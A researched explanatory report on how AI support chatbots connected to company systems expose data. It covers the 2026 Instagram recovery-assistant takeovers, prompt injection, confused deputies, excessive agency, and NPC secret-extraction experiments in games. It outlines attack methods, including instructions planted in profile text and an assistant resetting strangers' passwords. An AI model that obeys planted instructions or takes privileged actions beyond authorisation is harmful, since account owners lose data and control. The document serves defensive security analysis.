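# How chatbots with access to company systems expose stored data in games and other online services

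## How a chatbot gets access to stored data, and how that access is abused

Many companies answer customers' questions with a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that continues text one small piece (a "token") at a time. On its own, the model has no record of any customer's orders or payments. For support work, the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) connects it to the backend (the databases and internal services behind a website, app or game). The chatbot can then look up a record or change a setting, and people who misuse it can sometimes do the same to other people's accounts. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, intruders did this in spring 2026 with Instagram's account-recovery assistant, and Meta, which owns Instagram, reported that the breach affected 20,225 people.

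### One request, step by step

Take a fictional online game with 5 million accounts. Its support chatbot has three tools: one looks up a player, one reads a purchase history, and one changes the email address on an account.

The owner of account 731 logs in, opens the support chat and asks why the game charged them twice for the same item. The game has already authenticated the player, which means it has established who is making the request. Without involving the model, the game checked a password and its server associated the chat session with account 731.

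The chat software then assembles a prompt containing the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), a description of the three tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The model uses this prompt to produce a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, for example `{"name": "read_purchases", "arguments": {"account": 731}}`. The model has no connection to the database. Ordinary software receives the tool call and either runs or rejects it.

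The software should check authorisation between the tool call and the database. Authorisation means deciding whether this person may see this record or take this action. The software can compare the number of the account that logged in with the number in the tool call. If the call names a different account, such as 732, the software should refuse it, and nothing anyone types into the chat can alter the comparison. Once a call passes, the database returns the purchases, the software adds them to the prompt as tool output, and the model uses them to write a reply.

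Changing an email address calls for a further check, because whoever controls the address can usually reset the password. A careful operator therefore authenticates the player a second time, perhaps with a code sent to the old address. Support desks also serve people who cannot log in and so have no session to check their requests against.

The software that runs the tool calls often connects to the database through a service account (a login that belongs to a program) that can read every customer's records. The owner of account 731 has a right to only one of the 5 million records. If the operator left out the authorisation check, whether the other 4,999,999 are exposed depends on what text the model produces. The operator may have told the model, in the system prompt, to discuss only the logged-in player's account. That is a guardrail, an instruction or filter meant to stop a model from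 accepting or producing certain content, and it protects the records only while the model follows it.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

The system prompt, the player's question and the purchase records all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. This creates a problem that resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box, and the database runs them. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, as David C argued for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever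 fully prevent prompt injection.

Model makers try to restore a boundary with role tags, which mark each stretch of text as the operator's instructions, the user's message or tool output. They then train the model to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's. The model may use tool output to inform an answer but should never follow instructions in it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how strongly the tags affect a model's internal representation of text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag did not match. In one model, text in the style of a user's message scored 99.7% as user text under the correct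 tag and 87.6% when tagged as tool output, which shows that style largely overrode the tag.

The measured confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but another of their experiments suggests a cause. When they reworded the injected text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. These rates come from particular models in a laboratory and cannot be applied to any company's chatbot.

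Attackers exploit the weakness in two ways. The first, direct prompt injection, is text typed by the person chatting that makes the model act against its operator's instructions. For example, the owner of account 731 might write a message that reads like an internal notice from the game's staff, and the model might then look up account 732. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), however, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. He uses "jailbreaking" for users who trick a model into saying something embarrassing, and worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as a matter of bad publicity.

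In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in stored or retrieved text, and the model follows them when it reads that text for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed it working on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on purpose-built test applications using GPT-4. In the fictional game, an attacker could write an instruction into the free-text biography on a player profile. Weeks later, another player asks the chatbot about that profile, perhaps to report cheating. The lookup tool returns the biography with the rest of the profile, and the model may respond with a tool call that changes the email address on the asking player's account. The authorisation check described above would allow this call, because the session and the tool call are for the same account. A code sent to the old address would at least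 give the victim a chance to notice.

Filtering out suspicious sentences is hard because an attacker's planted instruction can look the same as a legitimate request. An attacker might plant a request to change an email address, but honest customers also send such requests to support desks every day. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a line that asks the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should treat that line as content to report, but if the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. A planted instruction can also name a condition, such as a later request to pay an invoice, and take effect only when that condition is met.

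### Whose authority the chatbot uses

Programs misused their permissions on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, which kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operating system therefore let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

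Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each action. A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy also pointed out that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The game's lookup tool could become unsafe in the same way. It does no harm on a screen for staff who may view any account, but it becomes dangerous once somebody connects it to a public chat.

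A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it act on an explicit grant of authority for each file. David C doubts that this works for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies, and says operators can reduce the risk but never remove it. He therefore advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. In the fictional game, the attacker could read 5 million purchase histories and redirect any account to a new email address. Models resist many attempts, but this standard is still reasonable because an attacker can keep trying through a chat window with almost no effort and may need to succeed only once.

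The worst possible damage depends on what the operator has connected to the chatbot. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses the term "excessive agency" for a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. If the game's managers wanted a chatbot only for billing questions, the email tool is excess functionality. A purchase tool that connects through a login with access to all accounts has excess permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives nearly the same example, a tool that should read one user's documents but connects with an identity that can read everyone's. A chatbot that can change an email address without the account owner's confirmation has excess autonomy. OWASP also lists a model's own invented output as a trigger, so data can be exposed without an attacker. For example, a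 chatbot that garbles an account number can show one player's purchases to another.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners again put prompt injection first, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be true, but the counts would look much the same if attackers seldom needed injection because simpler faults were available. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in the announcement from OWASP (2026), called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

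Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a narrower test that covers data theft. A system meets it by combining access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and a way to send data out. Besides email, stolen data can leave in the web address of a link that the user clicks or an image that the chat window loads from an outside server. Willison says vendors have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the way out. In the game, the purchase tool supplies the private data and player biographies supply the untrusted text. An attacker who planted a biography needs a way to send the data out because someone else is reading the chat, while one who is typing into the chat gets the data in the reply. The trifecta also leaves out harmful actions, such as changing the email address on an account, which can make a player lose the account before any data has left the system.

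### Four routes to exposure

The cases in the following sections reach customer data or accounts by four routes, and each calls for a different repair.

One way to abuse a chatbot's access is to persuade the model to break its instructions. The operator has told it to keep other players' records private, but the attacker finds wording that makes it produce the forbidden tool call. Better training or stricter filters can lower the success rate, while an authorisation check blocks the call even if the model produces it.

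Another method is to ask an ordinary question of a model that has too much access. The security firm AppSec Labs tested a client's support chatbot that could send any request it composed directly to the company's internal services. *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API* describes how a tester asked for their own account details and, in the same message, for the full list of users. The chatbot sent two requests, one of them to an administrators' export function, and the server carried out both. The tester had not tricked the model, and making it harder to trick would not have fixed the problem, because nothing in the system distinguished a customer from an administrator.

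Planted text is the route of indirect injection. The person at the keyboard is innocent and may be the victim.

Finally, even if the model is flawless, an attacker can bypass it through a fault in the surrounding software. For example, if the game stores chat transcripts at web addresses that end in consecutive numbers, a visitor could read a stranger's conversation by changing the number.

Outsiders often cannot tell which route was used, because only the operator can see the chatbot's instructions and the code. A conversation in which a chatbot hands over an account looks the same whether the model ignored a rule, never had one, or passed a proper request to software that failed to check it.

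### Grades of evidence

The evidence for these cases varies greatly in strength. In a *confirmed breach*, outsiders obtained data or control of accounts, and the operator or a public authority has acknowledged it. Even then, the extent of the breach may be uncertain. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about the Instagram breach, Meta gave 37 as the maximum number of users affected in the state, because some of them may have been rightful owners logging in. Meta listed the kinds of data an intruder could have reached but said it did not know what, if anything, an intruder had viewed.

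A *demonstration on a live system* is a test that researchers run on a product in public use, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat. It shows that the product had the weakness at the time, but not whether anyone used the weakness against customers.

An *anonymised client assessment* is a security firm's account of what it found in the system of a client it does not name, as in the AppSec Labs case. The firm has examined a real system closely, but no outsider can check its account, and it has services to sell. AppSec Labs reports that its testers gained full access to other users' data, but it reports only that the chatbot tried to fetch the information in response to a further request aimed at a payments system. The account ends with a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker takes control of the client's cloud, which the testers did not report as a finding.

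In a *laboratory experiment*, researchers test a system they set up themselves, as Ye and colleagues did. This lets them measure rates and isolate causes, which the other kinds of evidence rarely allow. However, the secrets are fake, and a commercial system may have checks that the laboratory version lacks, or lack checks that it has.

The weakest grade is the *unconfirmed user report*, which is a post, screenshot or video whose claims nobody with access to the system has verified. Such a report can turn out to be true. When Krebs on Security (2026) covered the Instagram takeovers on 1 June, much of its article relied on a video that hackers had posted on Telegram. Meta's letter to Nebraska followed four days later.

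### Telling a real leak from an invented answer

A screenshot of a chatbot listing strangers' names and orders may show leaked data or invented data. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a chatbot asked for another customer's records can respond with a neatly formatted table of made-up people.

Details that a chatbot makes up can still match real records. Suppose the fictional game draws its account numbers from 10 million possible values and 5 million are in use. A made-up number will then belong to a real player half the time. Common first names and popular items are even more likely to match. The useful check is whether that account, under that name, bought that item on that date.

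The operator can make that check against the database and can also read the logs. If no tool call fetched the record, and the text appeared nowhere in the prompt, the model did not copy it from the backend during that conversation. (It might still have memorised the record, if the operator had trained it on customer data.)

Researchers without access to the logs can test for leaks by planting a marker. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) uses this method for secrets in system prompts. The experimenters put a random string of letters and digits into the prompt, order the model to protect it, and count a leak only if a reply contains exactly that string. With the operator's permission, a tester of the game could open two accounts, store a random 12-character string in a private field of one, and try to obtain it through the other. If each character is one of 36 letters and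 digits, there are 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible strings, far too many for a correct answer to be a plausible guess. Counting only exact matches misses replies that reveal half the string or describe a record in other words.

Testers also have to check the account itself to confirm any action the chatbot reports, because it may reply that it has changed an email address when no tool call ran.

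## Instagram's account-recovery assistant, 2026

Between mid-April and the end of May 2026, Instagram's account-recovery assistant sent strangers the means to reset other people's passwords. Meta had built the assistant for users who were locked out, so it could not use a logged-in session to identify them. In these cases, it accepted an email address that the person had just typed as identification.

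In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta announced that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also said that its recovery process had become better at recognising a user's usual devices and locations, and that users could now record a selfie video as further proof of identity. The following March, Meta (2026) extended the assistant to Instagram and listed password resets among the actions it could take. Most of these actions were to work on Facebook first, but Meta had already started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada.

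The assistant met a need. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, users whose accounts had been stolen said they had no way to reach a human. Meta credited AI with helping to achieve a relative increase of more than 30% in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada in 2025. A relative increase of 30% would raise a success rate of 40%, for example, to 52%, but Meta did not publish the underlying rates. A success rate also does not show how often the wrong person recovers an account, unless the company counts those cases separately.

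### The takeover, step by step

Hackers shared videos and screenshots of the method on the messaging service Telegram, and journalists used these to describe the attack. Meta gave its own account of the fault in its letters to state attorneys general.

According to Krebs on Security, the attacker in one video first appeared to use a VPN, a service that relays a person's traffic through a computer elsewhere, which made the connection seem to come from in or near the target's home town. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connects this step with the "familiar locations" in Meta's December announcement. This is plausible, but Meta has not confirmed which signals the recovery system used. In March, Meta described an early test in which an AI system stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a password change and edits to the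 profile. A VPN server near the target's usual location would hide the first of these signals. Meta has not said whether that system was monitoring the accounts that intruders took over in the spring.

The attacker next asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the support assistant. The attacker gave the target's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The message that 404 Media reproduces is short and polite and contains no technical tricks.

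The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address. The video then showed the attacker typing the code into the chat and choosing a new password after a reset button appeared, according to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026).

The code failed as a security check because it proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, not that they owned the account. A code sent to the *old* address, as in the fictional game, would have tested whether they had access to the account owner's email.

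Meta describes the middle of the process slightly differently. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company wrote that a user of the tool could ask for a password-reset link by email. The system should have rejected the request if the user gave an address with no previous connection to the account, but it sent the link anyway. Meta doesn't mention a code typed into the chat or a change to the address on file in the letter. The hackers may have used a variant of the process that Meta described, or Meta may have simplified it. In both versions, the system allowed a reset using an address that the account's owner had never registered.

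With a new password, the attacker could log in as the owner unless the account also required a second proof of identity. The attacker could then read and change anything the owner could. Krebs on Security relayed a security blog's report that nobody had broken into a backend database. The attack did not require it, because each login opened one account's data through Instagram's ordinary screens.

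### Dates, numbers and data

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Word of the method was also spreading through several Telegram channels that day, and intruders defaced well-known accounts that weekend. Meta may have noticed the attack only after it became conspicuous, but the company has not said what alerted it.

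Sources disagree about the starting date. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed the vulnerability since March. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report based partly on internal Meta documents, says that hackers discovered the bug in May. Meta's filing deserves the most weight because only Meta has the logs. The dates may also refer to different events, since a few people could have discussed the flaw before the first misuse Meta found, and many more could have learned of it in May.

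The 20,225 figure is an upper bound under Meta's definition. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. SecurityWeek points out that the national total could be too high for the same reason as Nebraska's 37. A rightful owner who had forgotten the password and recovered the account from an unfamiliar phone could look much like an intruder in the records.

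The internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, of which intruders breached 20,000. The larger figure includes failed takeovers, so it overstates the number of hacked accounts. By Meta's count, the attack affected roughly 14,000 accounts without breaching them. Many of their owners may have had two-factor authentication, but the report does not break the group down.

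The documents also record that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken and changed. If all of these were among the breached accounts, intruders renamed more than one in six of the accounts they breached. Short or common usernames are bought and sold, and hackers claimed on Telegram that the names they had seized were worth more than half a million dollars. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) describes sellers advertising first names and country names. Thieves who wanted only a username to sell had no need to read anything in the account.

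Other intruders wanted to reach the accounts' followers. Isaac and Tan, citing the internal documents, name the home-security company SimpliSafe and a senior official of the US Space Force among those affected. The intruders posted pro-Iran messages on the official's account. The chatbot's role is less certain in the most famous case, in which someone posted political messages on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017. Many reports say the intruders got in through the chatbot. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web.

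Meta's list of what an intruder could have reached covers most of what an Instagram account holds:

- email address and phone number
- date of birth
- posts, photos, videos and stories
- direct messages
- activity and interaction history
- profile details
- connected accounts and linked services

Direct messages contain other people's words as well as the account owner's, so the number of accounts understates how many people's private information was accessible. Meta's letter says only that information about connected accounts and services was potentially accessible. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, goes further and interprets this to mean that hackers could take over linked accounts too.

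### Conflicting reports about two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, in addition to the password. Quartz (2026) reported that attackers could bypass it, but Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the Telegram video agreed with Meta, saying that their method had failed against every account with a second factor enabled. They were advertising their exploit, so they had little reason to understate what it could do.

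Treating the reset and the login as separate events resolves much of the conflict. The assistant could start a password reset on an account protected by a second factor, but the person with the new password still could not log in. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with resets but had not compromised them. An owner could easily mistake a failed takeover for a successful one, because the old password no longer worked and messages about resets kept arriving.

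One report does not fit this explanation. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said that intruders had hijacked her secondary account, which had a four-letter username, even though it had two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays her claim and adds that the password on her main account had changed again. It reports that both incidents happened after Meta had announced a fix. The main account's password change is consistent with a reset without a login, but the loss of the secondary account is not. The intruders may have used a different method, or there may have been a second weakness that Meta has not described.

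Meta's total of 20,225 accounts doesn't show whether intruders got past two-factor authentication, because it excludes every account that had it turned on. Still, Meta and the attackers independently described the attack the same way, and the only contrary claim, Wong's, has no published logs to support it. Two-factor authentication very probably stopped this attack at the login, though Wong's case remains an unconfirmed exception.

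### Who or what was at fault

Meta told Nebraska that the recovery tool "functioned as intended". The company blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to verify that the address the user supplied matched the one on the account. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, similarly told the Times that some internal back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent itself was not the cause.

Most press accounts attributed the failure to the conversation with the chatbot. Even after reading Meta's filing, *this week in security* wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) classed the attack as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared it to the social engineering of human support workers, whom callers can talk into handing over an account.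 Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, expected Meta to have blocked this tactic but argued that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, also strongly criticized Meta for connecting a support bot in a way that allowed a complete account takeover in a single step, but he thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift similarly told Reuters that the model could take privileged actions without privileged access controls.

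The public record supports Willison's reading better than the explanation that the chatbot was tricked. Direct prompt injection requires an operator's instruction to override, and nobody outside Meta has shown which instructions the assistant had. The message in the video does not look like an attempt to override any. It is not written as a notice from Meta's staff and contains no command to ignore a rule. An honest customer who had lost access to an old mailbox could have sent the same words. The attackers did lie about who they were, but the same lie would have worked on a plain web form that lacked the same check.

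Meta's explanation also involves checking whether an address matches the one on the account, which ordinary software can do exactly. If that check was missing, the system would have failed in the same way for every attacker who reached that point, whatever their wording. The scale of the breach fits this, since people could apparently succeed by copying the steps from a video. This is weak evidence, though, because Meta has not published the number of failed attempts. A model that let attackers through only one time in five could also have led to the loss of 20,000 accounts if they kept trying.

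Meta's explanation warrants caution because the company has a legal and commercial interest in claiming that its AI worked, and no outsider has examined the code. "Functioned as intended" is also a narrow defence. Perhaps Meta intended the assistant to take any address from the conversation, pass it on in a tool call and rely on other software to refuse improper requests. In that case the model worked as designed, but the design depended entirely on a check that was not working. Or perhaps the assistant had instructions to ask for proof of ownership and did not follow them, in which case both the model and the software failed. Outsiders could tell which happened from the system prompt and the logs of tool calls, but Meta has released neither.

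On either possibility, the missing check was what turned a request into a takeover. Had the software compared the addresses, a model that had been completely fooled would have produced only a rejected request. Of the routes to exposure, the case is closest to an ordinary question put to a model with too much access, combined with a fault in the surrounding software. (Meta's letter calls the missing step an authentication check. For a locked-out user, authentication and authorisation are hard to separate, because the proof of who is asking is also the only ground for allowing the reset.)

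This only partly answers Schneier's objection. An exact comparison of addresses works however an attacker words the request, so it does not matter that persuasive tactics are innumerable. But it also blocks some honest users, who can no longer open the mailbox on file. To help them, a support desk has to rely on other evidence, such as a familiar device or a selfie video, and a person or a program has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. If a chatbot decides, the attacker's choice of words matters again and Schneier's argument applies in full. Giving the decision to people does not guarantee security either. Attackers have taken over PlayStation accounts by persuading human support staff, although The Next Web asserts that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity.

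### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run internal help desks and other workflows, also let an email address serve as proof of identity. It became public in January 2026 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-12420.

On Instagram, attackers supplied their own address, and the system did not check whether it belonged to the account. In ServiceNow's case, an attacker could supply the victim's address, and the system would treat the attacker as the victim. The check missing from Instagram would not have prevented this, because the address would have matched.

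Knowing the email address registered to an account is almost no evidence of identity, since colleagues know it and company websites often list it. Being able to read a message sent to that address is reasonable evidence. A recovery system therefore has to check both that the person controls a mailbox and that the mailbox is the one registered to the account. Attackers got through Instagram's system because it made only the first check.

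### Repairs and what followed

Meta says it disabled the recovery tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attack. It also cancelled every outstanding reset link that the tool's faulty code path had generated. Meta required a security checkpoint before anyone could use a potentially affected account, and told the owners of those accounts to choose new passwords. The company promised to fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool, so that the system would verify an address against the existing account information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

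Stone announced on 1 June that the issue was resolved. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Android Authority relayed an allegation that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the screen and left the interface behind it open to anyone with a script. Nobody has confirmed this, and it contradicts Meta's letter. Some of the alarm probably came from the clean-up, since Stone warned that people might receive reset notifications or have to answer security questions, but that would not explain the hijacking of Wong's secondary account.

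Isaac and Tan quote internal documents recording a decision to leave all products on and pause a single experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", while other entry points remained available. This is compatible with the letter if the experiment was the only way to reach the faulty code. If other entry points led to the same code, pausing one of them would not have been enough. Meta has not published enough about the system's structure for outsiders to tell which was the case. The company also continued to expand its use of support chatbots. In early June it introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use to handle bookings and transactions on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

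Maine's entry dates the notice to affected people to 19 June and records that Meta did not offer identity-theft protection. Owners had received some warnings earlier, when Instagram started sending messages about suspicious activity in the first days of June. Wong told Reuters that regaining access took only five to ten minutes, but Wong is an experienced user describing a single recovery.

Meta told the Times that it was notifying regulators. To find clients, a website called ClassActionU invited affected users to join a possible class action. By early December 2026, there had been no prominent reports of a lawsuit, a regulator's penalty or a relaunch of the recovery tool, though an unannounced investigation could be under way.

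## Games: characters that chat, support desks and player accounts

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a game's own chatbot disclosing players' records, and nothing in games comparable to the Instagram breach. This is weak evidence of safety, because a studio may miss a small leak or keep quiet about one. The lack of confirmed cases may also reflect which chatbots players have attacked. In the best-documented case, they targeted a fictional character, and there is no sign that it could look up anyone's account.

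### Characters that chat

In *RyzaChat: AI*, a role-playing game for phones, players chat with Ryza, a heroine of the Atelier series whose replies are written by a language model. In late August 2026, shortly after the game came out in Japan, its developer Spiral AI warned players about two kinds of misuse, as Zotomayor reported in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (2026). Some players were using what Spiral AI called prompt injection, wording their messages so that Ryza gave explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. Others were extracting character assets and voice clips from the game's files. Spiral AI treated both as breaches of its terms of service and planned to work with the authorities on serious cases.

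The file extraction did not involve the model. If a game stores its pictures and sounds on a phone, a determined owner of the phone can usually copy them, along with anything else in the game's files. If a developer includes an access token (a digital credential that lets software act on a system without a password) in an app, everyone who installs the app has the token. Nobody has reported that Spiral AI made this mistake.

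Spiral AI already had three layers of filtering against manipulated messages, as Zotomayor described a month later in *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs* (2026). A separate "Game Master" model received each message first and removed inappropriate words. The model playing Ryza had instructions to avoid subjects unrelated to her character or the game's setting. Finally, the software deleted any reply that contained inappropriate expressions. The game also kept such content out of Ryza's memory, so a player who got one bad reply could not build on it in later sessions.

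Players still got around the screening, and Spiral AI has not explained which layers failed or how. The Game Master and Ryza are both models that process the player's words, so phrasing that misleads one may well mislead the other. A check on the finished reply is harder to manipulate, but it can only catch what it detects as inappropriate, and a player can steer a character into insinuations that contain no forbidden expressions.

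Spiral AI next planned to restrict what players could type, starting with an update in October, and was considering a cap on message length. Such limits reduce the range of possible attacks before any message reaches a model. If players could only choose from a fixed menu of lines, nobody could inject anything through the chat box, but the game would lose its selling point, open-ended conversation.

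Spiral AI also complained about altered or forged screenshots that misrepresented the game, and it began asking online platforms to take them down. A screenshot of Ryza saying something scandalous is therefore poor evidence that the model produced it.

None of this involved players' data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection and jailbreaking from system prompt extraction, which seeks the hidden instructions, and privacy leakage, which can involve personal information or training data. Success at one does not establish success at another. A player who gets Ryza to produce sexual dialogue has shown that her instructions are weak, but has not obtained those instructions or another player's email address.

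### The experiment with John and the Shadow Council

Some characters have to keep secrets, such as the culprit in a murder mystery, who must know about the murder without revealing it. In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested whether players could talk such a secret out of a non-player character (NPC), a character that the game controls.

The researchers invented a nobleman called John in a medieval town. In his system prompt, they wrote that he had once belonged to a secret organisation, the Shadow Council, and that he must not reveal this to the game's protagonist under any circumstance. They wrote 30 lines for the protagonist to say to him. In some, the protagonist asked about the Council directly. In others, the protagonist tried to win John's trust or ordered him to ignore his instructions. Each line was a separate conversation with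 no memory of the others. John was played by a single model with 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer.

The researchers read the 30 replies and labelled 3 of them (10%) as leaks. They counted any reply in which John "revealed or acknowledged the secret". They print all three leaks, and John does not say in any of them that he belonged to the Council.

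John came closest to confessing when the protagonist asked whom he really worked for. He replied, "I seek the Shadow Council's knowledge for the good of all," which suggests a connection without admitting membership. In another conversation, the protagonist dictated a confession for John to repeat, but John accused the protagonist instead, saying, "I can't believe you were part of the Shadow Council!" In the third reply, to a request that he imagine he was dreaming and confess, John reported whispers about the Council and its reach, which a townsman with no connection to it could also have done.

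So the labels count a mere mention of the secret organisation as a leak. John admitted his past 0 times out of 30, or once if a strong hint counts. The wider count is still useful, because John's prompt describes the Council as operating in secret, and in two of the three conversations he named it when the player had not. That alone may be a problem for a mystery writer. In the dictated confession, however, the player had supplied the name, and John revealed nothing.

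The experiment cannot show that the attacks caused these slips, either, because Shiomi and colleagues report no comparison with innocent small talk. A model this small, with a prompt largely about the Shadow Council, might have mentioned the Council in reply to an unrelated question. Using a random string as the secret would also have made the labels less ambiguous.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* used a secret of that kind, and the models did far worse. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, got the secret string out of 296 of 363 models (82%), although their instructions forbade revealing it even through poetry, riddles or games. The models included some that their makers had adapted for role-play. Role-play and storytelling account for more than half of the use of open models on the service that supplied them.

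Shiomi and colleagues measured how many fixed lines worked on one model, while the larger audit measured how many models failed at least once against an attacker who could keep trying and change tactics. Even a low success rate per attempt adds up. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 52% after 7 attempts and 90% after 22. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones, but players of a mystery game can spend whole evenings trying. The lines that drew out John's three replies were also very short, so a cap on message length, such as the one Spiral AI was considering, would probably have let them through.

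### What a character without tools can reveal

A character like John receives and returns text but cannot make tool calls. Its prompt contains a description of the character, the rules of the scene, the conversation so far and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions. Suppose the fictional online game with 5 million accounts had an innkeeper who worked like this. A player who got him to ignore all his instructions could make him recite his prompt or say anything else, but no wording would retrieve the purchase history of account 732, because no part of the system would fetch it. Any purchase history he gave would be invented, though some details might happen to match a real player.

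A model also retains some of its training data, so if the studio had trained the innkeeper on old chat logs or support tickets, he might repeat a passage from them. The studio can avoid this by leaving players' data out of the training material.

Character memory needs more care because it can expose one player's information to another. When a character remembers a player from last week, ordinary software has stored notes about that player and put them back into the prompt. If the software selects notes by the account number of the logged-in session, players see only their own history. A mistake in that lookup would put another player's notes in the prompt, and the character might reveal them even if nobody attacked the system. Memory shared between players is riskier still. If the software keeps one file of notes for an innkeeper who serves everyone in an online world, and a player mentions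 their real name and home town, the innkeeper could repeat both to the next player who asks for gossip.

The best way to protect plot secrets is to leave them out of the prompt until the player has earned them. Since the game already tracks which clues a player has found, it can wait to add the murderer's confession to the character's prompt until the player has the murder weapon. Before then, the prompt contains no confession to extract. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* likewise advises developers in general to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules outside the model. This method makes the writer's job harder, because a culprit whose prompt leaves out the crime cannot lie about it convincingly. And if the game runs the model on the player's own computer, as Shiomi and colleagues did, the player may be able to find the secret in the game's files.

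### A name from a private document

In August 2026, the solo developer of the tower-defence game *Operation Octo* accused Google's AI of leaking a secret from the game. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026), a player had been asking the AI about the game, and some answers seemed too well informed. The developer, who works as Klub Kofta Studio, suggested that the player ask about unannounced content. The AI answered with "Vantage Tripod", the name of an unreleased character. As far as the developer knew, that name existed in digital form only in a private Google Doc.

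Google replied that it does not use private documents, including Docs and Drive files, from its office services to train its foundational AI models. It added that search engines can index a publicly shared document if a link to it appears online. The developer told the news site Polygon that the name was not in the game's code, its files or its data on Steam, the online shop that sells it.

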